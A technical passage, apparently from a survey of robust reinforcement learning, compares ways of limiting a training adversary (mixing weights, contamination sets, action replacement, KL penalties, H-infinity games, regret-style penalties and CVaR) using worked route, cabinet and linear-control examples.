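Judging feasibility also takes a lot of compute. With three new tasks per round, three of every four policies that FARR trains are evaluators. In the robot experiments, each policy trained for 6 or 7 million steps, and each experiment took roughly 72 hours. For a simple force limit, calculating it from the motors' maximum torque takes much less compute.

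The evaluators' mistakes tend to make the adversary too weak. An evaluator that reaches λ shows that the task is feasible, apart from measurement noise, but one that falls short may have trained badly. This is most likely on hard tasks, which the protagonist most needs to practise. A designer could reduce the problem by counting a task as feasible if any stored policy, including the protagonist's own, reaches λ on it. PAIRED has a similar weakness, since the adversary has no reason to set a hard task that the antagonist can't solve. The learned critic of Schott and colleagues measures what the reference policy can earn, which may be much less than the best policy could earn.

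### Tasks that are solvable only one at a time

There may be no single policy that reliably solves every task in a set, even though each task is feasible by itself. For example, if a bowl is in one of two unlocked cabinets, and the protagonist doesn't know which and can open only one, no policy is guaranteed to find the bowl.

| Protagonist's choice | Bowl on the left | Bowl on the right |
|---|---|---|
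| Open the left cabinet | 1 | −2 |
| Open the right cabinet | −2 | 1 |
| Open neither | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1 both tasks are feasible, because an evaluator trained with the bowl always on one side learns to open the cabinet on that side. FARR therefore never penalises the adversary. If the adversary hides the bowl on each side half the time, opening a cabinet earns −0.5 on average, so the protagonist opens neither. No other threshold helps, since both tasks are feasible at any λ up to 1 and neither is feasible above it.

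Minimizing regret also favors opening neither cabinet, which has a regret of 1 wherever the bowl is, while guessing with equal probability has a regret of 1.5. Dennis and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply because no single policy succeeds on both tasks. The rule of Schott and colleagues could have the same problem if the agent couldn't tell which attack it faced, because Q_attack assumes a policy that has adapted to the attack.

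This may also happen with physical disturbances. A robot might need to lean left in one steady wind and right in another, and fall before it can tell which wind it is in. If every evaluator passes but the protagonist does badly, the designer can train another policy that receives the task as an input. If that policy succeeds on all the tasks, the protagonist probably lacks information, and more sensors or a memory of recent states may help more than a weaker adversary. In the cabinet example, a protagonist that could look inside first, at a penalty of 0.2, would score 0.8 wherever the bowl was.

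When the agent can't get that information, whether it is over-cautious depends on how often each task occurs in use. If the bowl is on the left nine times in ten, always opening the left cabinet earns 0.7 on average, and a protagonist that opens neither misses out on that reward. A feasibility rule can't correct this because it doesn't account for how common each task is. The designer has to stop the adversary from choosing the bowl's cabinet every time.

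## Mixing the adversary with nominal dynamics

One way to prevent this over-caution is to let the adversary choose the bowl's cabinet in only some episodes. Suppose it chooses with probability p, and otherwise the bowl is on the left nine times in ten, as it is when the policy is deployed. Always opening the left cabinet then earns at least 0.7(1 − p) − 2p on average. This is positive as long as p, the *mixing weight*, is below about 0.26, so the protagonist opens the cabinet. The adversary can do as much harm as before, but only in the episodes where it chooses.

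If the protagonist can't tell which kind of episode it is in, this kind of mixing weights nominal return by 1 − p and worst-case return by p, as in Xu and Mannor's weighted sum. Nie and colleagues train a policy on a similar sum, using one network to estimate nominal return and another to estimate return under the worst action errors. When the policy updates based on the two estimates conflict, the method removes from each update the part that works against the other.

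### Mixing at every step

Most of the literature mixes at every step instead. If P̄ is the nominal dynamics and the adversary chooses a distribution q over next states, the mixed dynamics are

P(s′ | s, a) = (1 − p) · P̄(s′ | s, a) + p · q(s′ | s, a).

The highest worst-case return from each state then satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 − p) · E[V(s′)] + γp · min over q of E_q[V(s′)] },

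where the first expectation uses the nominal dynamics. At p = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at p = 1 the adversary controls every transition.

In the route example, suppose the adversary always causes a fall when it controls an exposed step. The chance of falling at each exposed step is then p, so p replaces ε. The agent leaves the bridge at p ≈ 0.1056 and stays put above 0.375. If the adversary can only raise the chance of a fall to ε at the steps it controls, the same thresholds apply to pε.

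Mixing therefore describes disturbances that arrive at random well. In the earlier case where one exposed step in twenty had a 40% chance of causing a fall, setting p = 0.05 and ε = 0.40 gives the bridge a value of 8.82, its true average return, whereas a budget of one strike gave it a value of only 2.

Mixing also doesn't require the agent to count strikes, and there is never a point after which the policy can safely ignore the possibility of another one. But the adversary can't save its strikes for when the robot is most vulnerable, so a policy trained this way may do badly against a real attacker who waits for that moment.

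### An adversary that can send the system anywhere

The set of all mixtures with weight p is called a *contamination set*. The name comes from robust statistics, where Huber (1965) studied data where a small share of the observations can come from any distribution. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) uses this set for reinforcement learning. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for systems that face random perturbations, attacks or outliers in sampling, and *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it.

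In this set, q can be any distribution over states. The adversary therefore does most harm by sending the system to the state with the lowest value. Call that value m. The Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 − p) · E[V(s′)] } + γpm.

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it can't affect which action is best. To see what the agent is really optimising, subtract the constant k = γpm / (1 − γ(1 − p)) from every value. The remainder, U(s) = V(s) − k, satisfies

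U(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ(1 − p) · E[U(s′)] }.

This is the ordinary Bellman equation for the undisturbed problem with a discount factor of γ(1 − p) instead of γ, so the two problems have the same optimal policy.

The starting equation agrees with Wang and Zou's, except that they minimise costs and so have a maximum where the reward version has a minimum. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves the same equivalence. (Its formula for the constant omits a factor of γp, which makes no difference to the policy.)

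A common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is its effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ = 0.99, even a small p shortens this horizon a great deal.

| Mixing weight p | Discount factor γ(1 − p) | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 100 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 50 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.941 | 17 steps |
| 0.10 | 0.891 | 9 steps |

The adversary thus makes the agent short-sighted rather than careful. Suppose the agent can collect either a reward of 6 five steps away or a reward of 10 twenty steps away, and the worst state offers no further reward. Without an adversary, the distant reward is worth 8.2 and the near one 5.7. At p = 0.1, the distant reward is worth 1.0 and the near one 3.4. The agent switches to the near reward at p ≈ 0.024, even though the path to it is no safer per step.

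Distant losses shrink in the same way. A penalty twenty steps away counts for 82% of its full size without the adversary and 10% at p = 0.1, so the agent may do less to avoid it.

This happens because the adversary is equally dangerous everywhere, and no action lowers the risk. In the route example, the agent can lower its risk by choosing a route with fewer exposed steps, so the equivalence doesn't hold. The equivalence can also fail when episodes end. If a finished episode is worth 0 and m is negative, the term γpm penalizes every further step. The agent may then do best to end the episode early, as the protagonist in Lava World did.

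### Evidence from robust Q-learning

The contamination set is popular partly because it makes the worst case very easy to compute. Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning needs samples only from the nominal simulator and doesn't train an adversary. After each step it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ(1 − p) · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + γp · m,

where m is the lowest state value in its current table. They prove that the estimates converge to the right values, and that this takes about as many samples as ordinary Q-learning, within a constant factor.

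The method was tested on FrozenLake, a small grid task, and on balancing a pole on a cart. During training but not testing, the simulator sometimes moved the system to a random state. Robust Q-learning earned much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, and its lead grew as the probability p of a random jump increased.

It's hard to read this as evidence of protection against the worst case. Given the equivalence, robust Q-learning should learn much the same policy as ordinary Q-learning with a shorter horizon, so the gain may have come from the shorter horizon, which usually makes values easier to estimate. A comparison with ordinary Q-learning using the discount factor γ(1 − p) would help settle this.

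On a third task, driving a taxi around a grid, Wang and Zou compared robust Q-learning with a version of RARL whose adversary chose the next state with probability p. Robust Q-learning scored higher, and its scores varied less, in tests that sometimes sent the taxi to the state with the lowest estimated value. When a program can look up the worst state in a table, training an adversary to find it only adds a source of error, but a robot with continuous states has no such table.

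Wang and Zou also point out that every mixture with weight p is within a total-variation distance of p from the nominal dynamics. Some designers allow the adversary any dynamics within that distance, which gives it more freedom because it can take probability away from the best outcomes alone. (Wang and Zou call this larger set less conservative, but its worst case can't be better than that of the smaller set inside it.)

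Most real disturbances cannot move a machine to an arbitrary state. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore limits the adversary's part of the mixture to states that neighbour the current one. The adversary's term then depends on the current state, which gives the agent an incentive to stay away from the edge of a cliff.

### Replacing an action or blending into it

Another way to restrict the adversary is to let it act only through the machine's own motors. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two such models. Let a be the protagonist's action and ā the adversary's.

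- **Replacement:** the machine carries out a with probability 1 − p and ā with probability p.
- **Blending:** at every step, the machine carries out (1 − p)a + pā.

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, and the protagonist always commands 1 while the adversary always commands −1. At p = 0.1, under replacement the motor receives 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1 at each step. Under blending it receives 0.8 at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare replacement to a sudden push and blending to a constant force, such as extra weight.

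Blending permanently reduces what the protagonist can do. The shoulder motor described earlier can produce 40 newton-metres of torque and needs 25 to hold up the arm. If the adversary always commands full torque downwards, at most 40(1 − 2p) newton-metres of upward torque are left, so the robot can't hold the pose if p is above about 0.19.

Replacement is easier to solve. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after the machine carries out action a in state s, the value of a state is

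V(s) = (1 − p) · max over a of Q(s, a) + p · min over ā of Q(s, ā).

The protagonist's current action doesn't affect the second term, so each player can choose its best action separately and the protagonist never needs to randomise. But that term lowers the value of states where one wrong action would be disastrous, so the protagonist has a reason to avoid them. With blending, each player's best action depends on the other's, and Tessler and colleagues show that the protagonist may have to randomise.

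*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) builds on the replacement model, which it describes as closely related to total-variation sets.

### Which weight worked on simulated robots

Tessler and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on Hopper. They trained each configuration from five random starts and tested it over 100 episodes without an adversary, using robot masses absent from training. Replacement worked best at weights between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse at lower or higher weights. Blending often scored about as well, but its scores showed no clear pattern as the weight changed, which makes it harder to tune.

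They then used a weight of 0.1 for both models on other simulated robots, without further tuning. On most of these robots, both models did better than DDPG, an ordinary training method, whether or not random actions sometimes replaced the policy's own. So nominal return usually rose and, as with RARL, the robust objective alone can't explain the increase.

Better exploration is a likely cause of replacement's gain. Replacement beat DDPG on Hopper even without the random noise usually added for exploration, and its advantage depended on the adversary acting during data collection. Blending kept most of its advantage even when the adversary didn't act then. The gain isn't dependable, however, since Nie and colleagues found severe losses in nominal performance on HalfCheetah and Ant when they trained policies alongside an action adversary.

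Replacement also did worse than ordinary training on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit this task, or that a weight of 0.1 makes the adversary too strong. A weight that works for a hopping robot may therefore be too high for a machine that has little time to recover from a wrong action.

Performance also depends on how updates are split between the protagonist and the adversary. With replacement, the protagonist had ten updates for every adversary update. When Tessler and colleagues instead gave the adversary more updates than the protagonist, performance fell, although in theory the solution should be the same. They couldn't tell whether the stronger adversary led to a poorer solution or the protagonist had too few updates.

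### Averaging over several models

The designer can also spread the weight over many plausible models instead of giving it to an adversary. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, choose a probability distribution ω over the uncertainty set and maximise the average return

J̄(π) = average of J_P(π) over models P drawn from ω,

where J_P(π) is the policy's return under model P. They call this *soft-robust* training. More weight on pessimistic models makes the policy more cautious, and putting all the weight on the nominal model gives ordinary training.

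To compute this, they average the transition probabilities of all the models and solve an ordinary problem with the averaged dynamics. This is correct if the model is redrawn at every step, but it can give wrong values when one model holds for a whole episode. In the earlier storm example, suppose one day in five is stormy. The bridge then has an average value of 6 and the detour 2.8. The averaged dynamics give every exposed step a 20% chance of a fall on every day, which lowers the bridge's value to 0.24, so the agent takes the detour.

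Derman and colleagues compared soft-robust, worst-case and ordinary training on three small problems. In the first, the agent chose between a risky venture, a safe job and an option in between. The ordinary agent did best when success was likely and worst when it was unlikely. The worst-case agent earned a low but steady return, and the soft-robust agent's results fell between the two.

In the second problem, a cart balanced poles of different lengths. The soft-robust policy did better than the worst-case policy near the nominal length, and better than the ordinary policy on longer poles. Results were similar in the third problem, swinging up pendulums of different masses. However, the score there averaged only the best 200 of 800 episodes at each setting, so it doesn't show how often a policy failed.

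These results show that averaging can produce a compromise between ordinary and worst-case training, but not how to choose the weights, because Derman and colleagues drew them at random. Other weights made the policies more or less aggressive. If the designer has records of how often each condition occurs, those frequencies are an obvious choice, but a policy with a good average can still perform very badly under a rare model.

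### Close to nominal, but not always solvable

The main weakness of mixing at every step is that a fixed p limits how far the dynamics depart from nominal but not how much return the agent loses. Schott and colleagues make this point about mixtures in general, which they contrast with their reward-preserving attacks. These attacks keep a set share of the return attainable from every state.

The loss compounds over a long task. If the adversary takes control with probability p at each of n exposed steps on a route, and causes a fall whenever it does, the agent keeps a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ of the gap between the nominal return and the return from certain failure.

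| Exposed steps | Share kept at p = 0.1 | Largest p that keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.005 |

At p = 0.1, every exposed step is equally close to nominal in all four cases, but the longest route is almost impossible to complete. The figures assume that a single strike is fatal. A robot that recovers quickly from a wrong action can tolerate a much higher weight, which is probably why 0.1 worked on Hopper.

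Tessler and colleagues mention that the weight could depend on the state, so a designer could lower it wherever a single action by the adversary would end the task. But choosing the right weight for each state again requires an estimate of the return the agent can still earn from that state.

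## Charging the adversary for the disturbance it uses

Subtracting a penalty for each disturbance from the adversary's reward lets its strength vary from state to state without anyone having to choose a weight for each state. Under a cap, disturbances within the limit aren't penalized, so the adversary uses the whole limit wherever that does harm. With a penalty, it disturbs the protagonist only where the harm outweighs the penalty. A high penalty makes the adversary weak, and with an infinite penalty, training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

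### A price on relative entropy

Theorists often measure the disturbance by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal dynamics, or relative entropy. If p gives the nominal probabilities of the possible outcomes and q gives the adversary's, then

KL(q‖p) = sum over outcomes of q · log(q/p).

Suppose an exposed step has a nominal 5% chance of causing a fall. Raising that chance to 10% uses 0.02 units of divergence, raising it to 21% uses 0.15, and making the fall certain uses 3.0.

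Let R be the return of a fixed policy, which depends on the outcome. An adversary that pays τ per unit of divergence chooses q to minimise

E_q[R] + τ · KL(q‖p).

To solve this, multiply each outcome's nominal probability by exp(−R/τ), which favours bad outcomes, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The result is q\* = p · exp(−R/τ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−R/τ)]. Writing p in terms of q\* turns the expression above into

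τ · KL(q‖q\*) − τ log Z.

The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q\*. The adversary therefore chooses q\*, and the protagonist's objective becomes

−τ log E[exp(−R/τ)],

with the expectation taken under the nominal dynamics. This is the *entropic risk* objective. A policy that maximises it is the solution of the game with the priced adversary, although the formula contains no adversary. When τ is large, it is close to the mean return minus the variance divided by 2τ, so a weak priced adversary acts as a penalty on variance.

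In the original route example, the agent has no chance of falling under the nominal dynamics. A KL adversary couldn't make it fall without incurring an infinite penalty, because q/p is infinite when p is zero. If each exposed step instead has a nominal 5% chance of causing a fall, the objective has these values.

| Price τ | Bridge | Detour | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 7.15 | 5.20 | 0 | bridge |
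| 30 | 6.20 | 4.96 | 0 | bridge |
| 10 | 3.52 | 4.20 | 0 | detour |
| 3 | −4.18 | −1.28 | 0 | stay put |

The nominal chance of crossing the bridge is 0.95³ = 0.857, so at τ = 10 the bridge's value is −10 log(0.857e⁻¹ + 0.143e) = 3.52. The agent leaves the bridge when τ drops below about 12.8 and gives up below about 3.6. Setting τ too low therefore makes the agent over-cautious in the same way as setting the cap too high.

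At τ = 10, the adversary raises the chance of a fall to 19% at the first step of the bridge, 23% at the second and 28% at the third. It accepts a larger penalty for disturbance at the last step because the agent is then close to earning 10, so a fall does the most harm. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues show the same pattern, though their method sets a separate limit for each state and action.

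### The price that matches a cap

Now suppose that the adversary pays nothing but its total divergence over the episode may not exceed κ. By convex duality, the worst-case return of a policy is

max over τ ≥ 0 of { −τ log E[exp(−R/τ)] − τκ }.

The τ that attains this maximum is the penalty per unit of KL divergence at which an adversary without a cap would use exactly κ units. It is also the rate at which the worst-case return falls as the cap rises. Since the protagonist's policy and τ maximise the same expression, the best policy under any KL cap is also the best policy under the matching penalty.

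But the matching penalty coefficient depends on the policy. At κ = 0.15, the worst-case return is 2.74 for the bridge and 2.70 for the detour, so the agent takes the bridge. The matching coefficient is about 16 for the bridge and 10 for the detour. If a designer calculated the coefficient from the detour and used 10 everywhere, the agent would take the detour.

The two limits also differ in how much they lower a risky policy's return. A small cap lowers the return by about √(2κ) standard deviations, whereas a high penalty lowers it by the variance divided by 2τ. The bridge's return has twice the standard deviation of the detour's, so the cap lowers it by about twice as much and the penalty by four times as much.

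With a separate cap at every step, the equivalent penalty coefficient varies between states and actions. Satheesh and colleagues train a neural network to predict it. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) describes a similar method, RAPO. It uses a network to predict 1/τ, adjusts the prediction with a search to fit the cap, and uses the result to lower the value estimates from which the policy learns.

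In a deterministic simulator, each action has only one possible next state, so a KL adversary has nothing to reweight. RAPO therefore draws next states from a collection of simulators with different physical parameters. It also gives more weight to the simulators in which the current policy does badly, subject to a second KL cap.

On Walker2d, Kim and Sreenath varied mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. RAPO scored about as well as ordinary PPO within the training range, which was 20% either side of normal. Outside that range, PPO's return collapsed, RAPO's declined modestly, and RARL was unstable. Removing either the price network or the reweighting of simulators made the policy less robust.

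In a second test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a set path while carrying a load on a cable. The harder condition used a heavier load and a longer cable than any in training, and doubled the range of the random forces. The table gives the tracking error in centimetres for flights that didn't crash. PPO-DR is PPO with randomised dynamics, and EPOpt trains on the worst fraction of simulated models.

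| Method | Crashes, harder conditions | Error, harder conditions | Error, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO-DR | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO lost almost no performance under the training conditions and had by far the lowest error under the harder ones. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath report using 20 episodes, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers. If RAPO did fly 20 episodes without a crash, its true crash rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of penalizing the adversary's disturbance from that of the varied simulators, which only some of the other methods had.

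### A linear system with a price

In linear control, the usual price is on the square of the push. Consider a system with one number as its state,

x′ = x + u + w,

where u is the protagonist's action and w the adversary's. At each step the protagonist pays x² + u², for being away from the target and for effort. The adversary gains that amount and pays c·w².

The protagonist's optimal policy is u = −Kx. If Px² is the value of the game from state x, working backwards one step gives

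P² − P = c / (c − 1) and K = P − 1.

This table gives the resulting policies. The nominal cost is the total cost when starting at x = 1 with no disturbance. The last column is the cost per step under a constant disturbance of 1, which holds the state at 1/K.

| Price c | Gain K | Nominal cost | Part due to effort | Cost per step, steady push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0.447 | 3.62 |
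| 10 | 0.667 | 1.625 | 0.500 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 1.731 | 0.699 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |

Over-caution here means excess effort, whereas in the route example it meant inaction. The ordinary controller removes 62% of the error at each step. At c = 2 the controller removes all of it in one step, which more than doubles the effort and raises the nominal cost by 24%. A robot trained this way would look stiff or jerky.

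The first gains in robustness add little to the nominal cost. A price of 10 raises the nominal cost by 0.4% and lowers the cost of a steady push by 10%. Lowering the price from 3 to 2 raises the nominal cost by 16% and lowers the cost of the push by 19%. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove upper and lower bounds on the nominal loss that both shrink as 1/c², so doubling a high price c cuts the loss to about a quarter. According to the same bounds, the loss is small for systems that the controller can easily steer in every direction, and large when disturbances strongly affect the system even under the ordinary controller.

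When c is below 2, no controller can keep the value of the game finite. If the controller's gain is 1 or less, a steady push adds at least 2 per step to the protagonist's loss. This exceeds the adversary's penalty, so the adversary's net payoff grows at every step. A gain above 1 makes the controller overshoot, so a push that alternates in direction does even more harm. Lee and colleagues give the general condition for a solution, which in this example is P < c.

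A particular controller can break down even when the penalty c is high enough for the game to have a solution. At c = 3, the solution is K = 0.823. The ordinary controller, with K = 0.618, loses 3.62 per step to a steady push of size 1. This is more than the adversary's penalty of 3, so the adversary can make the controller's loss grow without limit. If training starts from the ordinary controller and lets the adversary fully respond, it may never reach the solution. The alternating training in Zhang, Hu and Başar's linear game failed in the same way.

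### H-infinity control and risk sensitivity

The smallest penalty weight on the disturbance that keeps the game's value finite is the square of the best amplification bound in H-infinity control. In this example that bound is √2. Morimoto and Doya found that their equations had no solution when they set the bound too tight, which is equivalent to setting the penalty weight too low.

The linear game is also a case of entropic risk. If the system has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, adding a push w changes the distribution by a KL divergence of w²/(2σ²). A penalty of τ per unit of divergence is therefore the same as a penalty of cw² on the push, with c = τ/(2σ²). With σ = 1, the breakdown at c = 2 happens at τ = 4, where the average of exp(cost/τ) becomes infinite. This can't happen in the route example, because no return is below −10.

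Jacobson showed in 1973 that minimising the expected exponential of a quadratic cost gives the same linear controller as a game of this kind. In 1988, Glover and Doyle connected these risk-sensitive controllers to H-infinity bounds. *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (2019) uses one learned version of the game. It trains a neural-network disturber whose reward is the protagonist's cost minus a penalty proportional to the size of the disturbance.

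Lee and colleagues cap the adversary's average squared push over a long run, in a system that also has random noise, and search for the penalty c at which the adversary exactly reaches the cap. In the example above, with noise of standard deviation 1, the root-mean-square push is 0.22 at c = 10, 1.74 at c = 3, and about 17 at c = 2.1. Near the breakdown, a small change in c therefore greatly changes the adversary's strength. Setting a cap avoids this danger because every finite cap has a matching value of c above the breakdown.

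### Soft robust decision processes

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the price to general decision problems with discounting. They call these problems "soft robust", but they don't average over models as Derman and colleagues do. The adversary may choose any dynamics at any step and pays a penalty for departing from the nominal ones. A penalty that is zero inside an uncertainty set and infinite outside it gives back the hard cap. With a KL price, the Bellman equation is

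Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − γτ log E[exp(−V(s′)/τ)],

where V(s′) is the highest Q value in the next state. Because the formula applies the risk adjustment at every step and then discounts, the result generally differs from the entropic risk of the total discounted return.

An experiment tested this on 14 states arranged in a circle, where the agent could move left, move right or stay. At a low noise level, the agent had a 1% chance of landing one place to either side of where it intended. At τ = 10, the best policy was to stay at the highest reward, in a region where a slip would lose a lot of reward. At τ = 1, the best policy was to move to a medium-risk region. When the noise was 15% on each side, the best policy at τ = 1 was to move to the safest region.

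Policies trained with a smaller penalty on the adversary's disturbance did worse under small changes in the dynamics but better under large ones. They were about as robust as policies trained with a KL cap, and sometimes more robust when the changes were much larger than the cap allowed. These results are encouraging, but the problem was small enough to solve exactly.

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues learn the average of exp(−V/τ) directly from recorded data, because the logarithm of an average is hard to estimate from samples. On a test problem with 100 states arranged in a circle, the learned policies were more robust than an ordinary one. Lowering the penalty on the adversary made them more robust still, but it also made training less stable.

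The exponential explains much of this difficulty. When the agent takes the detour, 5% of its nominal attempts end in a fall. These falls contribute 8% of the average of exp(−R/τ) at τ = 30 but 92% at τ = 3, so the estimate at τ = 3 depends almost entirely on rare events. With rewards between 0 and 1, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the data needed is smallest when τ is about 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return. At a tenth of that τ, the bound is about 650,000 times larger. They don't know whether learning needs this much data or whether a better proof would lower the bound.

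### Charging for making the task harder

A designer can also charge the adversary for making the task impossible, however large or small the disturbance. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, train an adversary to maximise

α · (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) · (best possible return).

An *oracle* agent trained in the conditions that the adversary creates provides an estimate of the best possible return. At α = 1 the adversary is the ordinary worst-case one, and at α = 0.5 it maximises regret, as in PAIRED. Dividing the adversary's objective by α shows a penalty of (1 − α)/α for every point by which the adversary lowers the best possible return.

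Suppose the protagonist gets a reward of 9 out of a possible 10, and the adversary can block the task so that no reward is possible. At α = 0.6, blocking gains the adversary 9 and incurs a penalty of 6.7, so it blocks the task. At α = 0.5, the penalty is 10, which exceeds the gain, so the adversary leaves the task alone. An α above 0.5 may therefore restrain the adversary early in training but stop working once the protagonist becomes good at the task.

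The results fit this calculation. In a simulated moon landing, the adversary delayed the protagonist's commands by up to ten steps. Huang and colleagues found that policies trained at α = 0.4 and 0.5 coped well with delays. Those trained at 0.6 and 1 were over-conservative, and those trained at 0 were not robust. A version that adjusted α automatically did about as well as the best fixed values. Every method did badly when the delay was longer than four steps.

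In a second task, the protagonist had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. The worst-case adversary learned within about 20 rounds to block the lane, and the protagonist's reward stayed at its minimum for the rest of training. At α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and then immediately move to the far lane, and it did much better across the whole range of aggressiveness.

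Part of the improvement came from the training method. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. Huang and colleagues treat the protagonist as the first player, since a designer has to deploy a policy before it meets the disturbances. Each update to the protagonist accounts for how the adversary's policy will change in response. With α fixed at 0.5, training on the landing task was more stable with this method than with two simpler ones. However, the method requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks.

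### Paying the adversary to hold back

The semi-competitive game of Ma and colleagues rewards the adversary for keeping its disturbances small. The adversary disturbs a simulated car's acceleration and steering. At each step it earns whatever the protagonist loses, plus 3 points for each disturbance that stays below its limit. While the protagonist is weak, the adversary can do harm with mild disturbances and still collect the bonus. As the protagonist improves, mild disturbances do less harm, and the adversary has to give up some of the bonus to use stronger ones.

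The bonus is the same however far below the limit a disturbance is, so it doesn't work as a penalty on each unit of disturbance. It is also large, since two bonuses are worth 6 points and the protagonist can earn at most about 3.5 in a step. Ma and colleagues set each bonus at 3 points after trying several other values.

They trained protagonists with and without the bonus, both under RARL and under neural fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against an average of its opponent's past behavior. Only the protagonist trained by self-play with the bonus clearly beat the ordinary policy. It had no collisions under strong random disturbances or against a newly trained adversary. When they limited how fast the steering could change or changed the distance between the axles, it was safer than the ordinary policy but slightly less efficient.

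RARL with the bonus still did worse overall than the ordinary policy, so the bonus wasn't enough by itself. The comparison also used only one trained network per method, so luck may explain some of the differences.

*ARC* leaves the adversary's reward alone and adds a term to the protagonist's training objective to preserve its ability to drive in ordinary traffic. A non-zero-sum game doesn't necessarily have a milder adversary. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses such a game to focus the adversary on causing dangerous events, and constrains the protagonist's training to keep its policy from drifting. The paper reports a success rate at least 27.9% higher than that of earlier methods.

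### When a price is easier to set

A penalty on the adversary suits problems where the designer has a good nominal model but no clear idea of how wrong it might be. Zhang and colleagues recommend it for this case, where any boundary around the plausible dynamics would be arbitrary. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the actual dynamics move away from the nominal model, whereas a cap guarantees nothing about dynamics outside its uncertainty set. For any actual dynamics q and nominal model p, the expected return is at least the entropic value minus τ · KL(q‖p). The detour's entropic value at τ = 10 is 4.20, so if the true chance of a fall is 10% instead of 5%, the guaranteed expected return is 3.99 and the actual one is 4.40.

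A cap is easier to set when the evidence is in physical units, such as a motor's maximum torque or a record of wind gusts. It also doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, whereas τ does. If a designer multiplies every reward in the route example by 10 and leaves τ at 30, the agent behaves as it did at τ = 3 and stays put. Anyone who changes the reward function therefore has to set τ again.

A designer can choose the penalty weight τ by estimating how far the odds of a bad outcome might be from their nominal value. An adversary with a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a bad outcome against a good one by exp(G/τ), where G is the difference in return. If the designer believes that the odds of a fall could be up to five times their nominal value, τ should be G/log 5. For the detour G is 16, which gives τ ≈ 9.9, and for the bridge G is 20, which gives τ ≈ 12.4. The agent takes the detour at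 both values of τ.

When a learned adversary pushes a robot during training, the designer can try several penalty weights and record the pushes the adversary uses under each. If the pushes are much larger or more frequent than those the robot is likely to meet, the penalty weight is too low. The designer should repeat this check as training continues, because the same weight can lead to different pushes once the protagonist has improved.

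## Optimising the worst fraction of outcomes

A designer can choose a fraction α and train the policy to maximise its average return over the worst α of episodes. At α = 0.1, only the worst tenth of episodes count. Unlike a penalty on the adversary, α doesn't have to be reset when the scale of the rewards changes. A small α makes a policy cautious in the same way as a strong adversary, and an exact formula relates α to the adversary's strength. No such formula exists for RARL's force limit, although Pinto and colleagues describe it in terms of percentiles.

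### Value at risk and CVaR

Let R be the return of one episode under a fixed policy. It varies from episode to episode because of luck. The *value at risk* at level α, written VaR_α(R), is the return that marks off the worst α of episodes. Formally, it is the smallest number z for which the probability that R ≤ z is at least α. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average return within that worst share:

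CVaR_α(R) = (1/α) · ∫ VaR_x(R) dx, with x running from 0 to α.

At α = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As α approaches 0, it approaches the lowest return that can occur.

Many papers define CVaR more simply as the mean of all returns at or below the value at risk. The two definitions agree when returns vary continuously, but not in the route example. Suppose again that each exposed step has a nominal 5% chance of causing a fall, so the agent falls on 14.3% of its attempts to cross the bridge. At α = 0.5 the value at risk is 10. Every attempt scores 10 or less, so the simpler definition averages all of them and gives 7.15. The correct calculation averages only the worst half of attempts, which consists of all the falls and enough successes to make up the rest, and gives 4.30.

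The bridge is therefore worth 10 − 2.85/α and the detour 6 − 0.8/α, as long as α is larger than each route's total chance of a fall. For smaller α, the worst fraction of outcomes contains only falls, so the route is worth −10.

| α | Bridge | Detour | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 5.20 | 0 | bridge |
| 0.75 | 6.20 | 4.93 | 0 | bridge |
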